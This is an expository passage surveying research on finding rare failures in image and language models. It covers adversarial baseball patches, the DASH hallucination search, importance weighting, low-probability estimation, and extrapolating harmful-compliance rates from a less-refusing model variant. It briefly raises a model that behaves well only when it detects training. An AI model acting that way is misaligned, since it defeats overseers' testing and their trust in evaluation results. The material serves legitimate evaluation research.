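When Carter and colleagues compared the activations behind "grey whale" and "great white shark", one synthetic picture on the shark side resembled the red stitching of a baseball. The network seemed to use the same feature for stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. To test this, they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the top label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the top label became "baseball". A feature for steam locomotives also seemed to help the network recognise the air tanks of scuba divers. Pasting noodles next to a frying pan, which was expected to push the label towards "wok", had less effect.

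Carter and colleagues then tried ten patches for each of these comparisons on 1,000 training photographs of the starting class. The patches produced the predicted label in about two out of five images, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check that it did not work merely by covering part of the object.

A feature seen in synthetic pictures correctly predicted the effect of adding photographed objects, which is good evidence that the cause lies in the network. It is weaker evidence that the failure will matter, since few users would send a collage of a whale with a baseball in the corner. Carter and colleagues chose the class pairs by hand and tested only one network, and they note that not every pair yields a patch that works.

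### Generated images that lead to real photographs

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, went further and looked for untouched photographs. Their system searches for images that lead a vision-language model to report an object that is not there. For each object, such as a dining table, it works as follows:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest a dining table without containing one.
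2. A diffusion model turns each description into an image in a single step. The search adjusts the numbers that encode the description, so that the model under test answers "Yes" to "Can you see a dining table in this image?" while a separate object detector finds no table.
3. For each resulting image, the system retrieves the 20 most similar pictures from ReLAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web. It keeps those that also mislead the model and in which the detector finds no table.
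4. For each picture it keeps, it retrieves 50 more that are similar but not near-duplicates, and checks whether they mislead the model too. It then groups the successful ones into clusters.

The search in step 2 minimises

−ln p(Yes) − ln(1 − p(object)),

where p(Yes) is the model's probability of answering "Yes" and p(object) is the detector's confidence that the object is present. An image with values of 0.9 and 0.05 scores 0.16. If the search simply draws a table, the values might be 0.99 and 0.9, which gives a much worse score of 2.31.

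Augustin and colleagues ran the system on 380 objects and three open models: PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, one built on the Vicuna language model and the other on Mistral. They also ran it without the diffusion model, using the written descriptions to retrieve photographs directly. In total, they found about 950,000 misleading images in more than 19,000 clusters, about 607,000 of them using the optimised images and 340,000 using the written descriptions.

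The optimised images also led to less obvious errors. Searches using written descriptions for "dam" returned waterfalls and other water, while searches using the optimised images also returned cartoon frogs, orange leaves, bare feet and a park bench. PaliGemma wrongly detected a leopard in photographs of beads. Augustin and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to associate beads with leopards from "leopard beads", which have a leopard pattern, though the beads in these photographs had no such pattern.

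The object detector sometimes misses an object that is present, so the researchers inspected ten of PaliGemma's images for each of the 380 objects. The object was present in 5.2% of these images and 7.8% were ambiguous, so about 87% were clear errors. PaliGemma's answers also depended on the wording of the question. It answered "Yes" to an average of 71.6% of its images across 11 wordings, but to 31% when the question was close to one used in its training.

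Many of the photographs misled models that were not used to find them. On average, photographs found for other models misled the Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT 56% of the time, the larger Qwen2-VL model 18% and Llama 3.2-VL 11%. These rates may partly reflect a general tendency to answer yes. Among three versions of LLaVA-NeXT with different language models, the Vicuna version was misled most often, but it also answered yes most often when the object was present.

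To make a harder test, Augustin and colleagues collected 1,341 photographs in which both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL reported an object that two people agreed was absent. Of four other models they tried, GPT-4o-mini did best but still reported the absent object in 23% of the photographs. The other three did so in 40% to 59%, compared with 3% to 5% on POPE, an older test of the same kind of error. Fine-tuning also suggests that the fault lies in the model and is partly correctable. Training PaliGemma on other photographs from the search raised its accuracy on the harder test, which also includes photographs that do contain the object, from 56.4% to 68.0%, but slightly lowered its accuracy on POPE.

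Because the final images are real photographs, artefacts of the diffusion model cannot explain these errors. The errors are also not isolated, since the clusters in step 4 contain about 50 images on average. But the system deliberately looks for misleading images, so its results do not show how often the errors occur in use. A failure also depends on the question. Few people would ask a model whether a picture of beads contains a leopard, but a program that labels pictures by asking about every object on a long list would routinely ask such questions.

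### From generated cases to a rate in use

A tester can convert a failure rate on generated cases into a rate in use by importance weighting. Let F(x) be 1 if the model fails on input x and 0 if it does not. Let p(x) be the probability of x in use, and q(x) the probability that the generator produces it. The failure rate in use is the sum of p(x)F(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

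Σ p(x)F(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x).

The right-hand side averages over generated cases, weighting each failure by p(x)/q(x), as in the derivation of the propensity bound. Here the generator must be able to produce every input on which the model fails in use.

Suppose the model fails on 10% of generated cases, and such cases are 10,000 times rarer in use than in the generator's output. The estimated failure rate in use is then 0.1 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. If the ratio of 10,000 could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way, the estimate ranges from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. For a system that handles a million inputs a day, that is between one failure every ten days and 1,000 failures a day.

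Even this range includes only part of the risk. The average weight over all generated cases equals the share of real use that the generator covers. If every weight is 1/10,000, the generated cases cover 0.01% of real use, and the calculation leaves out any failures in the other 99.99%.

For single images, the weights are usually too uncertain to be useful. An error of 0.01 bits per dimension in a density model amounts to about 31 bits for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which changes its weight by a factor of about two billion. A few cases can also dominate the average. If 1,000 generated cases all fail, and 999 of them have a weight of one in a million while the other has a weight of 1, the estimated failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. Without that one case, it would be 1 in a million.

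The method also requires a known q(x). A sampler such as Bayes-TrEx draws codes from a density that the tester has written down, at least up to a constant. Gradient ascent and evolutionary search provide no q(x), so the weights cannot be calculated.

In practice, it seems better to estimate weights for whole categories. If one in 10,000 frames of a vehicle's recordings shows a cyclist in fog, and every generated frame shows a cyclist in fog, the weight is 1/10,000. The tester must assume that generated cyclists in fog are about as difficult for the model as real ones, but can check this on the few real frames. The assumption will usually be false if the tester found the generated frames by searching for failures.

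### Estimating very small probabilities

Some failures are too rare to find by random sampling, even when the input distribution is fully known. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) call the task of estimating their probability low-probability estimation. The tester has a model, a precisely specified input distribution and a yes-or-no property of the output, and wants to know how likely the output is to have that property. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes the experiments in more detail.

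The experiments compared methods for estimating how often a small language model, with one, two or four layers, would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. The inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words, in which every token is independent of the others. For each distribution, the researchers chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, measured using a very large number of runs. The methods could use only about 65,000 runs. With that many, random sampling would produce the most common target 0.65 times on average and the rarest 0.000065 times.

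Two of the four methods use importance weighting with a distribution q that favours prompts likely to produce the target. The simpler one changes the probability of each token separately, according to how much the gradient suggests that the token raises the target's score. It misses effects that depend on several tokens together, for example when the target's score is high only if the last two tokens are the same. The other method avoids this by taking a random walk through whole prompts, with

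q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(M(x)/T),

where M(x) is the target's score after prompt x and T sets how strongly q favours high scores.

The other two methods extrapolate, so they don't need to find a prompt that produces the target. One records, for each ordinary input, the gap between the target's score and the highest score. It then fits a Gaussian to these gaps and calculates the probability that the gap closes. The other, more elaborate method records the model's last internal activations for each input and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real records into over four billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of synthetic records that would produce the target.

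The importance-weighting methods did best overall. The simpler version did better on smaller models, and the random walk did better on larger ones. Recombining activations came next, and the Gaussian method was barely better than giving the same estimate every time.

Extrapolation can still work where no search could. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating outputs as random gives an estimated probability of 1 in 2^256 for that output. This matters for a model that behaves well whenever it detects that it is in training, because testers may be unable to write a prompt that it does not detect as training. Wu and Hilton add that developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of failure, which generalises the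 usual practice of training on failures found by search.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) criticise how this comparison scored its methods. For the rarest targets, importance weighting often finds no suitable prompt and estimates the probability as zero, which the original score would penalise infinitely. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it.

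They also estimate a rare event in stages, since a probability of 1 in a billion is the product of nine steps of 1 in 10. Their method starts from ordinary internal activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and repeats with a stricter threshold. It then multiplies the fractions that passed each stage. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. Recombination tends to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates were penalized far more, as they would be if missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

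These results are still far from solving the problem of the cyclist in fog. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that assuming independent input tokens is restrictive and that harmful behaviour usually involves long outputs. These methods also assume a precise description of what users will send, which testers rarely have.

### Extrapolating from a model that fails more often

*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) estimates how often rare failures occur in longer, freely sampled responses, using a second version of the model that fails often. In the paper's example, the failure is that Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, complies with a harmful request, and the second version mostly lacks the tendency to refuse.

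Their method blends the two models' scores for each next token. The blend is the second version at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. They measure how often the blend complies at several values of α, starting where the rate is near 50% and moving towards the original until no response in the sample complies. They find that the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line over this range, so they extend the line to α = 1.

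For example, suppose the rate is 10% at α = 0.5, 1% at α = 0.65 and 0.1% at α = 0.8. It falls by a factor of ten for each 0.15 increase in α, so the line reaches about 0.005% at α = 1, or 1 in 22,000. A few thousand responses could be enough to measure the first three rates, while estimating the rate at α = 1 directly would take several times 22,000 responses.

Importance weighting could also use the second version, but the weight of a whole response is a product over all its tokens. If the original model gives each of 200 tokens 0.95 times the probability the second version gives it, the weight is about 1 in 29,000. If the ratio is 0.90, the weight is about 1 in 1.4 billion. Small differences per token therefore make the estimate very noisy. The propensity bound, which also uses a second model, avoids this noise but can be far too low.

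Pernice and Aranguri took requests that Qwen had refused 100 times in a row and tested whether the method could distinguish those with at least one compliant response in 100,000 from those with none. It did this as well as random sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and better than importance weighting. This shows that the estimates rank requests well, but they could still be consistently too high or too low.

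They also point out that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere. The line matters most where the original model's failures are rarest, which is also where it is hardest to check. It could also miss a failure that the original model reaches in a different way from the second version, because the measured part of the line would contain little evidence of it.

The method estimates the failure rate for a given request, so the tester still has to know how often users send such requests to predict how often failures will occur. At 1 failure in 20,000 responses, 1,000 requests a day would produce a failure about every 20 days. Ten requests a day would take more than five years to produce one, and 100,000 would produce about five every day.
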